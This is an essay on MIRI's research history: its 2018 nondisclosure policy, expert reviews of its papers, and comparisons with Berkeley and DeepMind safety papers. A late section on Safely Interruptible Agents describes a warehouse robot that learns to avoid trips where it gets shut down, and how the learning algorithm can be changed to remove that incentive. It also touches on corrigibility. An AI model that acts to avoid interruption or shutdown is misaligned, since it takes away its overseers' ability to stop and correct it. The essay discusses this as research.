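MIRI called its new policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them, usually for a particular expected benefit to safety. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, Axios described the policy as a break with computer science's tradition of openness. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, thought it was useful that somebody had tried it, if only because others could learn from the consequences.

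Nate Soares gave five reasons:

1. MIRI was in a hurry to reduce existential risk.
2. Outsiders would gain little from its half-finished thoughts.
3. Its researchers would make faster progress if they did not have to explain and justify their ideas to a wide audience.
4. Some insights might help others build more powerful AI, and researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about this.
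5. Even if such a worry turned out to be silly, it was better to examine it before releasing an idea to the world than before mentioning it to a colleague.

These reasons mix three motives, each of which would keep different results unpublished. If MIRI wanted secrecy, it would withhold only dangerous results. If it wanted to work faster, it would withhold anything that takes a long time to write up, however harmless. If it was indifferent to outside readers, it would withhold whatever only MIRI found interesting.

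The case for secrecy depends on what kind of theory of safe AI MIRI finds. Soares suggests that it could resemble either interval arithmetic or probability theory. In interval arithmetic, a program works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, so the square root of "between 4 and 9" is "between 2 and 3". This protects users from rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster. If MIRI's theory were like that, MIRI would want to spread it as widely as possible. Probability theory, however, helped researchers develop programs that can recognise a cat in a photograph. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind of theory MIRI would find.

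MIRI had this worry before it adopted the policy. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quotes, recalled that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. But MIRI did release it, two years before the policy.

MIRI was also slow to write up some work that it wasn't keeping secret. Soares mentions that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the problem about trusting successors. He planned a paper on it, which he said would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually", but he wasn't spending much time on writing papers. MIRI still listed the paper as forthcoming in its review of 2018. Soares also reports that researchers felt their thinking ranged more widely at closed retreats, where they knew nothing would leave the room, though this was their impression and not based on a comparison of what they produced.

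Indifference may matter most for conferences, because a conference paper has to interest reviewers. Soares wrote that people looked at MIRI "kind of funny" when its staff were excited about logical induction, and that readers of its papers often badly misunderstood why it had written them. He concluded that people weren't getting much out of his explanations. He argued that most scientists could have skipped Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks and waited for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce them to a few equations. MIRI had begun encouraging its researchers to worry less about wide appeal, even in their public work.

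MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to attract and judge new researchers. Raising money would also be harder, because donors would see less of its work. MIRI would get less feedback from visitors and other scientists, and researchers elsewhere would lose the chance to build on its ideas. Keeping work private would take effort and strain relationships. Soares said MIRI would work hard to offset some of the damage to recruitment, and he wasn't very worried about slowing down other researchers. He expected MIRI to suffer the other drawbacks in full.

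He also wrote that these drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. By 2018 it had more money and thought other groups could handle outreach. This suggests that MIRI's earlier papers were partly a way to find recruits, collaborators and donors. A technical report on a website could do that without being accepted by a conference.

### What stayed public

Some of the work on embedded agency remained public, including the *Embedded Agency* survey. Scott Garrabrant, who led the research on agent foundations, had predicted MIRI's 2018 progress in five areas. He later rated the published work below his predictions in three areas and equal to them in two. The biggest gap was in research on how agents model the world they are part of, where he had predicted "modest" progress but rated it "limited". MIRI explained that more of the year's research had stayed private than he expected,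 and warned that the ratings did not measure its overall progress.

Some work was unavailable even though it was not secret. For example, MIRI described a new version of logical induction by Sam Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen that nobody had yet written up.

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) lists much later public work but warns that it was "unrepresentative" of the research as a whole. Garrabrant had developed Cartesian frames. Standard models have an agent and an environment exchange actions and observations through a fixed channel, while his framework treats that boundary as one of several ways to divide the same situation. Kosoy and Alex Appel had developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for agents that may not have considered the true description of their environment. Abram Demski picked out four of his own write-ups, including a revised argument against causal decision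 theory that he called "a large-ish decision theory result".

Secrecy can't explain why Demski's argument came out as a forum post, because anyone could read it. If MIRI thought a result was important and safe to release but still put it on a forum, it more likely did so because a journal article would have taken too long or because the readers it wanted were already there.

### How the undisclosed research fared

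The private work that MIRI's leaders cared about most began in 2017. It involved writing software, much of it in Haskell, to test ways to make a mind easier to understand. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, which trains modern neural networks through small, repeated adjustments.

In its review of 2018, MIRI called its progress on this work "steady and significant", though slower than it would have liked. Two years later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the theory was wrong. Outsiders could hardly help him find out, because MIRI had not published the technical details. MIRI had expected in 2018 to lose this kind of feedback.

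At least one MIRI employee judged its public work more successful than its private work. Speaking personally in a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, the employee called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk" whose ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing".

### From research to policy

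MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan while supporting its older research on a smaller scale. In 2023 it prioritized policy and communications, as its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained in its 2024 strategy update. MIRI now thought it very unlikely that researchers would learn to align smarter-than-human AI before somebody built it. It had been pleasantly surprised by how seriously the public and politicians took the danger after the release of ChatGPT, so it put more hope in an international agreement to halt development. One staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was still MIRI's greatest strength and that it should try to build a consensus among scientists.

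The change ended MIRI's agent foundations team. Abram Demski (2024) announced the team's elimination in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, a little over a month after losing his job. At the end of that year, MIRI (2024) described its "scaled-back alignment research ambitions" and said that a new technical governance team had papers on the way.

MIRI (2025) describes technical research as its main focus from 2000 to about 2022, when it turned to "raising an alarm". This simplifies the history, since by MIRI's own earlier account it did mostly outreach between 2006 and 2012. MIRI still supports "a small amount" of technical alignment research, but its best-known work of 2025 was a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

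A lack of money isn't keeping MIRI from reviving the old programme. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI had roughly tripled its reserves, with $3.4 million from the fundraiser, $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. In 2026 MIRI has been posting policy memos, launching a news channel called AI StopWatch, and writing about a workshop on technical AI governance at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

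### Whether the timing fits

The 2018 policy can't explain why MIRI had so few papers at AI conferences before 2018. It also didn't stop peer-reviewed publication afterwards. Critch's paper, Kosoy's paper and *Cheating Death in Damascus* had all circulated before the policy began, and they appeared in journals in 2019 or 2020.

The low priority MIRI gave to publishing is a better explanation, because it goes back to 2013 and fits the technical reports, the shortage of writers and the long delays. But it doesn't fit MIRI's statement in 2016 that it wanted papers at conferences like UAI. MIRI may have lost interest within months, since it moved much of its effort to the new private research early in 2017. It may also have submitted papers and had them rejected.

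### Choice or inability

Critics have replied that outsiders can't distinguish a group that chooses not to publish from one that is unable to. In an online exchange with Soares in late 2016, one critic argued that nobody could tell whether MIRI's insights were real until they led to good papers or earned other researchers' respect. If experts could appreciate the work only after long conversations with MIRI, he wrote, it seemed "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". He bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI's research would be no more favourable. He lost the bet, and the money went to MIRI.

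A reader of MIRI's new strategy made a similar complaint in 2024, asking why MIRI put its main views on LessWrong rather than in journals. Another reader answered that academic publishing was ten to a hundred times slower than writing for the media. A third pointed out that MIRI had held these views for decades.

In 2016 Soares accepted some of the blame, saying he had explained MIRI's reasoning badly. He hoped that convincing a few researchers would eventually lead to the textbooks and courses the subject lacked. In 2018 he argued that confused ideas become clear with time, and that it made little sense to push them on anyone before then. He may be right, but this gives outsiders nothing to check in the meantime. MIRI's 2020 admission of failure is more informative. An organisation using privacy to hide its failures would hardly have announced one, but after the announcement nobody could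 assume that MIRI's unpublished work included the successes missing from its public record.

The older work is easier to judge. MIRI's researchers could get through peer review, since journals of logic and philosophy accepted their papers, but its staff reached the leading AI conferences only with outside co-authors. In its review of 2013, MIRI reported that the most common complaints from the top researchers it wanted to work with were that its work was not formal enough or took too much effort to understand. Nearly everyone at its workshops was under 30 and had published little, and MIRI thought more experienced people would be better at writing for peer review. Choice and inability may have reinforced each other, because a group that finds papers slow to write has a good reason to write fewer, and then gets less practice.

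## What reviewers said about both kinds of paper

Two sets of expert reviews survive from 2016. One consists of four anonymous NIPS reviews of the CIRL paper. The other comes from Open Philanthropy, which asked its advisers and a group of academics to assess five pieces of MIRI's research before it decided on a grant.

### The reviews of CIRL

NIPS accepted the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, although its reviewers were lukewarm. They liked the model best. Reviewer 2 praised the "general unifying framework", which treats IRL and optimal teaching as cases of a single game. Reviewer 3 thought the model was novel and might have practical uses. Reviewer 1 also called the work novel and noted that the reduction to a POMDP made small problems solvable. Reviewer 4 doubted the paper's novelty and technical quality.

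None of the reviewers praised the mathematics. Reviewer 2 called the theoretical results "quite straightforward" and some of the proofs "a bit hand wavy". Reviewer 3 said the results "did not seem particularly deep" and that the paper's value depended mainly on how realistic the model was.

Reviewer 4 thought the proof of the POMDP reduction was "either wrong or not clear enough". In the proof, the robot simulates the coordinator, but the coordinator also chooses a decision rule for the human, and the robot cannot act for the human. This looks more like a fault in the explanation than in the theorem, because the robot only has to work out both sets of instructions and follow its own. Reviewer 4 also rejected the proof of another theorem, and seems to have criticised the paper for assuming expert demonstrations, an assumption the paper argues against.

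Reviewer 1 asked whether the counterexample to expert demonstration worked only because the human and the robot had different actions available. It did in the published example, which uses paperclips and staples. If the robot had the same three options as the human, making one of each would never be better than making two of whichever she preferred, so she could do what was best for her and the robot could copy her. The navigation experiment is a partial answer to the objection, because the human steers the same robot that later works alone.

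Reviews of the experiment were mixed too. Reviewer 1 wanted real data. Reviewer 2 wondered whether the teacher did better only because the human gave a single demonstration. That is a good question, because an expert who started from several places might have revealed just as much. Reviewer 3 called the improvement "quite significant" but wasn't sure what the robot was doing on the grid. All four reviewers rated their confidence at 2, meaning they had read everything and understood it "reasonably well".

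None of the reviewers mentioned superintelligence, shutdown or AI safety. Reviewer 3 came closest, asking for a fuller explanation of King Midas for readers who didn't know the story. The reviewers judged the paper as a contribution to research on robots that learn from people, which supports the view that familiar methods and framing helped. But the published reviews include no overall scores or reason for the decision, so they don't show what outweighed the doubts.

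### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

Open Philanthropy put far more work into its review. MIRI sent it five papers or results from the previous 18 months, all on highly reliable agent design (HRAD). Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student provided outside reviews. Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

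The fifth item was logical induction, which MIRI considered more impressive than its older work. MIRI had not yet written it up and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and one adviser, Christiano, reviewed it after an in-person presentation.

Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers' comparison with an unsupervised graduate student applied to all five items together. They also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

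Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews, five by outsiders and four by advisers. The outsiders answered questions about novelty, technical quality and clarity, and estimated how long someone else would need to get similar results. The advisers' form was mostly about whether the work would make AI safer.

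*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, the paper from the ITP conference, was the clear exception to the verdict. It concerns software that installs a new version of itself only after proving that version safe. Gödel's theorems prevent a program from proving that its own logic is sound, so the paper arranges the logics in layers. A program that can check n layers of future versions may approve one that can check n − 1. The outside reviewer called the paper "exceptionally well-written" and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The main criticism was that nobody had yet tried the method on a real self-updating program.

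The two advisers who read it doubted that it mattered much for safety. One thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but rated it "less promising than usual" because they expected AI systems to reason by rules of thumb rather than by proving theorems. The other thought it was about as promising as other safety research, most of which they considered speculative.

*Inductive Coherence* got worse reviews. It describes a program that takes a mathematical statement and a number n and estimates the statement's probability. As n grows, the estimates converge to values consistent with the logical relationships between statements, so the probabilities of two statements that can't both be true add up to no more than 1. One outside reviewer liked the general area and knew of nobody else doing quite this kind of research, but couldn't see why these were the right properties to want.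 The program's running time is doubly exponential in n. The reviewer also suspected there was no way to compute how close an estimate was to its final value. (Garrabrant and colleagues later proved something similar about logical induction.) The other outside reviewer asked for natural examples in which the program gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not.

The first reviewer had also glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and wrote that their authors were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer said to take this with "a huge grain of salt".

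The third paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, is about predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish. If the result of the nth computation arrives after a delay of about eⁿ steps, then by step 1,000,000 a forecaster has made a million predictions but seen only about 14 results. The paper proves that a forecaster can still approach the best possible predictions under strong assumptions, including access to a predictor that already makes the best possible predictions.

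One outside reviewer found gaps in the main proof and thought they would take considerable effort to fix. This reviewer listed nine related works, some of which the paper had missed, and found it almost "self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power in a paper about having too little. The second outside reviewer said a competent graduate student could derive the main results in "a day or two", while the first had estimated a couple of weeks for an expert, plus a month or two to write the proofs properly. The second reviewer knew of no other work on unbounded delays, but the first named a 2013 paper whose main theorem allowed them.

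### Easy mathematics on both sides

Reviewers of both kinds of paper called the theorems straightforward, questioned proofs and asked for more realistic examples. Simple mathematics evidently didn't prevent a paper from getting into NIPS.

The reviewers differed more about what the mathematics was for. Even the sceptical readers of CIRL, apart from Reviewer 4, thought someone might want to use the model. The outside readers of *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* mostly could not see why anyone would want the properties the papers proved. This fits the earlier suggestion that MIRI had to convince reviewers that its questions mattered before its results could impress them. The paper on proof checking had an advantage here, because specialists were already building systems that reason about themselves.

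The comparison is rough because it includes only one Berkeley paper, which NIPS accepted, and because the reviews had different purposes. The NIPS reviewers were helping to choose papers for a conference. Open Philanthropy wanted to know how hard MIRI's results were to obtain, and it also wanted its advisers to judge whether the results would reduce the risks from AI. An adviser who found a paper irrelevant to AI risk might still have accepted it for a conference. One adviser thought *Inductive Coherence* was significantly better written than the average conference submission they reviewed, but rated its promise for safety as average at best.

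MIRI's reviewers also knew whose work they were reading. The comment about computer science sensibilities was partly a judgement of the group, the kind of judgement NIPS tries to prevent by hiding authors' names.

Open Philanthropy's choice of papers may have hurt MIRI too. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, to judge what another new researcher might add, and wanted to avoid papers that Christiano had worked on with MIRI. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* was the one paper that MIRI had written with publication in mind. It was on MIRI's original list, but Open Philanthropy left it out, perhaps partly because Christiano had co-written the earlier paper on reflective oracles that it builds on.

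### What MIRI expected

Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to predict the reviews before they began. Soares (2016) published his predictions in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*. The table gives his probabilities that outside reviewers would consider each paper bad, "meh" or good.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What the outside reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
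| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Clear or correct in parts, but not very interesting |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Minor result with doubtful proofs |
| *Optimal Predictors*, an unpublished draft by Kosoy | 40% | 35% | 25% | Reviews not public; "very mixed" overall, including the advisers' |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | Novel, difficult and well written |

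For the grain-of-truth paper, he put the chance of a good review at 40% or more.

MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" and mostly in line with these predictions, though it had not been very confident in them. That description fits the reviews of the two papers on logical uncertainty whose reviews are public. Soares had even predicted that reviewers would accuse *Asymptotic Convergence* of ignoring standard simplifications. But he gave the proof-checking paper only a 10% chance of the reception it got, and he said he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws. The gaps in the proof of *Asymptotic Convergence* were at least serious enough for MIRI to publish clarifications and update the preprint.

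Soares also expected the reviews of *Inductive Coherence* to resemble "the IJCAI reviews", which he had already forwarded to Open Philanthropy. He predicted that reviewers would find the paper well written and correct, but say that the mathematics might not have been hard and the purpose wasn't clear. His mention of the IJCAI reviews is rare evidence about MIRI's submissions, and it shows that MIRI had sent at least one paper to IJCAI or a connected event. Soares names neither the paper nor the outcome, but a rejection seems likely because MIRI's bibliography has no paper from IJCAI's main programme in these years. MIRI's low output at conferences was probably not entirely by choice.

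In reply to the reviews, Soares agreed that neither paper on logical uncertainty was very interesting by itself, but MIRI cared about how they fitted together. *Inductive Coherence* describes a method that respects logical relationships between statements, while *Asymptotic Convergence* describes one that learns from patterns. The obvious ways of doing these two things turned out to be incompatible, and MIRI's attempts to combine them led to logical induction. The reviewers could hardly have seen this from either paper alone, and MIRI accepted that its explanations might have been weak.

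He also denied that a doubly exponential running time was a serious fault. Earlier ideal methods of prediction could not be computed at all, so he considered a computable method progress, even if it took doubly exponential time.

One of his technical replies concerned a reasonable suggestion that missed the paper's point. The first reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* asked why it didn't use the standard method of averaging several predictors and giving more weight to those with the best records. That method can fail when a single coin toss determines every result in a batch, each batch is about ten times as long as the last, and the forecaster sees the results only when a batch ends. After a batch of 100 heads, a predictor that always says "heads" has been right at least 100 times out of 111. The standard method therefore gives it nearly all the weight, even though the next toss is still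 fair and the forecaster should give heads a probability of one half. The paper discusses an example like this, but either the reviewer missed it or the paper hadn't made its relevance clear.

Yudkowsky thought technical difficulty was the wrong standard. In an email that Soares published with his comments, he wrote that MIRI is "flailing around" on any problem whose solution looks hard. He expected the ideas that eventually make AI safe to have simple cores, and reviewers who hadn't struggled with the problem to think they could have come up with those ideas themselves. He may well be right about good ideas, but bad ideas can look simple too, and he didn't give reviewers a way to tell the two apart.

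### Whether it was a fair hearing

The critic who later lost $1,000 betting on Open Philanthropy's next review was not persuaded by MIRI's reply. In an online exchange with Soares, he argued that MIRI should have submitted the papers academics were most likely to admire, because people already doubted the technical quality of its work. He also found it hard to imagine a fairer review, because Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI, Dewey had spent 100 hours on its research, and outside experts had read the papers. He thought a simpler explanation than misunderstanding was that MIRI was working on the wrong problems, doing mediocre research, or both. Even so, he thought the comparison with a graduate student was harsh, given how the papers had been chosen.

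Soares answered that MIRI had few papers to choose from, and that Open Philanthropy's conditions narrowed the choice further. If he had wanted to impress reviewers, he would have replaced the two logical uncertainty papers with the grain-of-truth paper and Andrew Critch's extension of Löb's theorem. He admitted that the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* had taken less than a week. He thought the impressive part was noticing that there were two separate abilities to formalise, and that the simplest way to get one conflicted with the simplest way to get the other.

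Soares also blamed himself for how the discussions with Dewey had gone. When Dewey wrote up his understanding partway through, it was often very different from what Soares had meant. It is a little worrying if someone with Dewey's background could misunderstand so much after so many conversations, because a conference reviewer would have had only the paper.

But reviewers don't have to understand a paper fully to accept it. One of the NIPS reviewers was unsure what was happening in the CIRL experiment, and another seems to have got the main assumption backwards. CIRL may have fared better than MIRI's agent theory because a paper about a helpful robot still sounds useful to a reviewer who only half understands it.

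### Dewey's assessment

In 2017, Dewey returned to these questions in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*. He was sympathetic to MIRI's argument that people who don't understand how an AI system should reason will make mistakes in designing one. But he thought such research had only about a 25% chance of applying to advanced AI. He knew of no case where a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he thought this made a much weaker case than the one MIRI was making.

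He gave about a 20% chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help people build safe AI if they did little other safety research. He lowered this to about 10% after taking other research into account. He was roughly 75% confident that other approaches were more promising, especially training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He still wanted to fund some of MIRI's work, because few others would do it and he respected the judgement of MIRI's staff.

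Part of his case was that the research had few strong supporters among AI researchers. He accepted that social factors explained some of this, since MIRI was outside academia and wrote in an unusual way. But he would have expected less accurate, less nuanced and more dismissive reviews if such factors had largely determined them. Most reviewers had described the papers' questions and conclusions thoughtfully, and some had been impressed by the work on proof checking.

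The published reviews largely support him. They contain mistakes, but the critical reviews address particular definitions and lemmas, and even the reviewer who complained about MIRI's computer science sensibilities gave five technical reasons for disliking *Inductive Coherence*. But accurate reviewers can still share a taste, and people partly learn a taste for efficient algorithms from their field. Dewey was only moderately confident about the outside reviewers and relied more on the four advisers, whom he knew better.

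A commenter on Dewey's post objected that all four advisers had a background in machine learning or favoured it as a way to make AI safe, so they might have the same blind spot. Another replied that Christiano had started out with MIRI's approach and probably knew its work better than anyone outside the organisation. The first commenter then listed several people from MIRI's research forum whom Open Philanthropy could have asked. Open Philanthropy noted that Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the four about MIRI's work. That could be because people see more of the work's value as they get to know it, or just because people who like a subject stay with it.

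Dewey also pointed out that AI researchers had taken up other topics MIRI had proposed, such as corrigibility and how to specify values. If they were ignoring highly reliable agent design because it came from MIRI, they would probably have ignored these topics too. But Russell's group promoted these topics, which weakens the argument because both the topic and the people presenting it had changed.

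He then gave a counterexample to his own argument. He was "pretty sure" that MIRI's decision theory was a very significant advance in philosophy, yet it had won fewer supporters among professional philosophers than he would expect for such good work. He attributed this to social dynamics and poor communication, an explanation he had mostly rejected for AI researchers.

He treated the cases differently because what he called "a very small number of philosophers" had seriously studied the decision theory and thought highly of it, and he had found no good objections to it. He knew of nothing comparable for MIRI's work on reasoning. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on private conversations with those philosophers. It also became less clear-cut once Open Philanthropy received its very positive outside review of logical induction, which it reported that October.

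## Cases in which one factor changed and the others did not

Dewey's argument about corrigibility was a rough natural experiment in which two things changed at once. Individual papers allow closer comparisons, because some share an author, a problem or a formalism with a paper that appeared elsewhere. These comparisons are few, and none isolates a single factor completely.

### A known problem for idealised agents

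The grain-of-truth paper answers a question from game theory that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. They studied players who learn about one another by repeating the same game forever. If each player acts on its beliefs as well as it can, and gives some positive probability (the "grain of truth") to what the others will actually do, play approaches a Nash equilibrium. The paper otherwise looks like typical MIRI work. Its agents depend on a reflective oracle, nobody could run them, and Leike and colleagues call the results "purely theoretical".

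Giving players such beliefs is surprisingly hard. Suppose two people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each assumes the other will cooperate until a particular round, or until someone defects, and then always defect. The best reply to uncertainty about the round is a strategy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth. This can fail if they also consider tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move. MIRI's announcement of the paper describes a player who thinks the other will probably always defect but might be playing tit for tat. Her best plan may be to defect until the other cooperates and then switch to tit for tat. That plan was not among the strategies the players considered, and adding it may create yet another best reply.

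Leike and colleagues avoid this problem by considering every strategy that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. The best replies to strategies in that set also belong to it.

"A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" also shows that players who don't know which game they are in can keep playing badly. In its example, one player in Matching Pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the time. The second could do better by changing its play, but it will never try if it starts out almost certain that any change would mean getting no reward ever again. Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to how probable it is, and acts for a while as if it were true. Agents that do this explore enough to approach an equilibrium in any computable game.

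*Reflective Oracles* (2015) used the same device as the 2016 UAI paper, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, and had already shown that agents with an oracle play Nash equilibria. A short version appeared at a logic conference. The UAI paper also addressed a recognised open problem, on which other researchers had proved several impossibility results, and gave a way to approximate the oracle. Jan Leike was a new co-author. The step about Thompson sampling relies on another 2016 UAI paper, which he wrote with Tor Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter, and the proofs about several agents are in a separate work of his.

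UAI accepted a paper on MIRI's kind of agent when it addressed a question other people had already asked. The comparison can't separate the effect of the question from the effect of having Leike as a co-author, because he may have been the reason the paper addressed that question.

### A shutdown problem that standard algorithms could solve

*Safely Interruptible Agents* appeared at the same conference. Orseau worked at DeepMind. The paper lists Armstrong's affiliations as the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, where he was a research associate, according to MIRI. He had also co-written *Corrigibility*, which addresses the same concern.

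*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, uses the example of a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains someone shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, going outside is worth only about 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay inside, which nobody wanted to teach it.

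Whether it learns this depends on a small detail of the algorithm. After each action, a learning agent revises its estimate Q of what the action was worth. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, move the estimate towards different targets:

- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which assumes that the agent will take the best available action next;
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent really does take next.

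If a shutdown is treated as an action forced on the robot, it doesn't affect Q-learning's estimate of the trip's value, which stays at 1 (leaving discounting aside). Sarsa's estimate is 0.5 because it averages in the shutdowns. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They then fix Sarsa by updating it on the action its own policy would have chosen.

The last part of the paper is much closer to MIRI's kind of theory. It proves that an uncomputable agent, one that can learn any deterministic computable environment, can also be made safely interruptible. The agent must sometimes ignore the button, because constant interruptions would stop it from exploring. At step t it obeys with probability 1 − 1/log(t + 1). With natural logarithms, this is about 86% after a thousand steps and 93% after a million, which is too unreliable for a real machine.

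The introduction to Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* cites Omohundro and Bostrom on superintelligent agents, which evidently did not stop UAI from accepting the paper. The problem had changed since *Corrigibility*. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already written a correct reward function, and require only that interruptions not distort what the agent learns. They do not require the agent to keep its shutdown button working or to build obedient successors. Within those limits they reported a solution, whereas *Corrigibility* had reported that none existed. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, called the paper groundbreaking and described its subject as part of corrigibility "as seen from a machine learning paradigm".

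The paper may have been helped by having a DeepMind author. Newspapers described the result as Google's "big red button", although the other author worked at Oxford and MIRI. But reviewers at UAI, unlike journalists, normally could not see the names on a paper.

### One researcher, several formalisms

Tom Everitt changed the mathematics he used, but throughout he worried about agents that pursue the wrong objective or interfere with their own rewards. His early papers analysed AIXI-like agents and appeared at the specialist conference on artificial general intelligence. He reached the main programme of IJCAI in 2017 with a paper that used MDPs, and AAAI in 2021 with *Agent Incentives*, which used causal diagrams. Hutter, who invented AIXI, was still a co-author on the reward tampering paper in *Synthese*.

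This is what one would expect if familiar formalisms helped papers get published. But Everitt also moved from the Australian National University to DeepMind, gained experience, and found new collaborators, any of which could also have helped.

The Causal Incentives Working Group's list of papers allows a narrower comparison, among work Tom Everitt published after he had joined DeepMind and adopted causal influence diagrams. His early work on incentives from this period still first appeared at a workshop or as preprints. To get into a conference's main track, it needed a set of finished theorems and perhaps also an example about university admissions.

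Afterwards the group moved closer to the subjects it had started with, and conferences kept accepting its work. NeurIPS published a formal definition of deception in 2023, with experiments on learning agents and language models. In 2024 ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, gave *Robust agents learn causal world models* an honourable mention for its outstanding paper award. The paper is about what any sufficiently adaptable agent must know about its world, a question MIRI's researchers could well have asked, but by then the group had several years of published results to build on.

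### Berkeley's rejected paper

Berkeley's failures should be as informative as its successes, but they are harder to find. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues (2020), looks like a candidate because it has the same subject and sponsors as the CIRL paper but appeared at a workshop. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops* lists it among the best papers there. According to NeurIPS's page for the workshop (2020), the papers were "non archival", so Shah and colleagues could still submit theirs to a conference or journal. It isn't clear whether they did, or what reviewers said if they did. *AssistanceZero* (2025) also cites the paper beside CIRL as a source for assistance games, so it was hardly a failure with readers.

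An earlier rejection, of Lawrence Chan's paper about a human who has to learn what she likes, is much better documented. Chan began the paper in the summer of 2017 as an undergraduate intern at CHAI. Hadfield-Menell suggested the idea, and Chan drafted a new version of CIRL in less than a week, according to his own account, *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*.

Solving it took longer because the robot now needed a probability for each belief state the human might be in, which was far more than the usual POMDP programs could handle. Chan instead trained a neural network to play the robot, with five simple learning programs taking turns as the human. The International Conference on Machine Learning rejected the paper in April 2018.

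The reviewers raised objections that MIRI's researchers would have recognized. They thought the framework was very general, but most of the experiments covered only the multi-armed bandit, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. They asked what the lesson was and whether any theorem supported it. Many misunderstood which player the neural network controlled. Chan admits he left much of the writing to the last two or three days.

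That autumn he narrowed the paper to bandit problems, retitled it and added theory. In a companion post, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, he says the new version did not mention CIRL, which he now considers an overreaction to the reviews. This post names a different conference as the source of those reviews. After missing another deadline, the team submitted the paper to a smaller conference on human–robot interaction that the two professors on the team liked, and it was accepted.

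The people, the institution and the basic idea stayed the same while the scope, the theorems and the conference changed, so a Berkeley affiliation and an assistance game were not enough to get a paper accepted. The institutional view is also most persuasive here, because the group had a routine for dealing with rejection. Chan was applying to graduate schools and then starting at one, and his supervisors knew where else to submit. The drawback was that the bandit setting, in his words, "cut away most of what made the original formalism interesting".

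Chan also remembers that the CIRL researchers wrote "robot" partly because some academics were still "pretty allergic" to the term "AI". This is direct evidence that they chose their wording with reviewers in mind, but not that the wording got any paper accepted.

A general framework could be accepted despite this sort of criticism. In 2020, NeurIPS accepted seven papers by CHAI's researchers (CHAI, 2020). That year it also accepted *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, which offers a single formalism for many ways of learning what people want. According to the published summary of the decision (NeurIPS, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, 2020), reviewers at first wondered whether the paper was closer to a literature review, but they changed their minds after the authors replied, because the formalism made it easier to compare many existing algorithms. A framework for logical uncertainty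 had no such collection of algorithms to organize.

### Decision theory in causal notation

The causal incentives group once used its own notation to study a MIRI subject, how an agent's decision should affect what it expects to happen (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, 2023). Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Under evidential decision theory, the agent treats its own cooperation as a sign that the copy will cooperate too. Under causal decision theory, it does not, because nothing it does can affect the copy. Under functional decision theory, which MIRI proposed, the agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the program that both run.

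The last of these is hard to express in an ordinary causal diagram. A mechanised graph adds a node for the rule behind each variable, so it includes an agent's policy as well as its action. MacDermott and colleagues use these graphs to distinguish the main decision theories and classify others.

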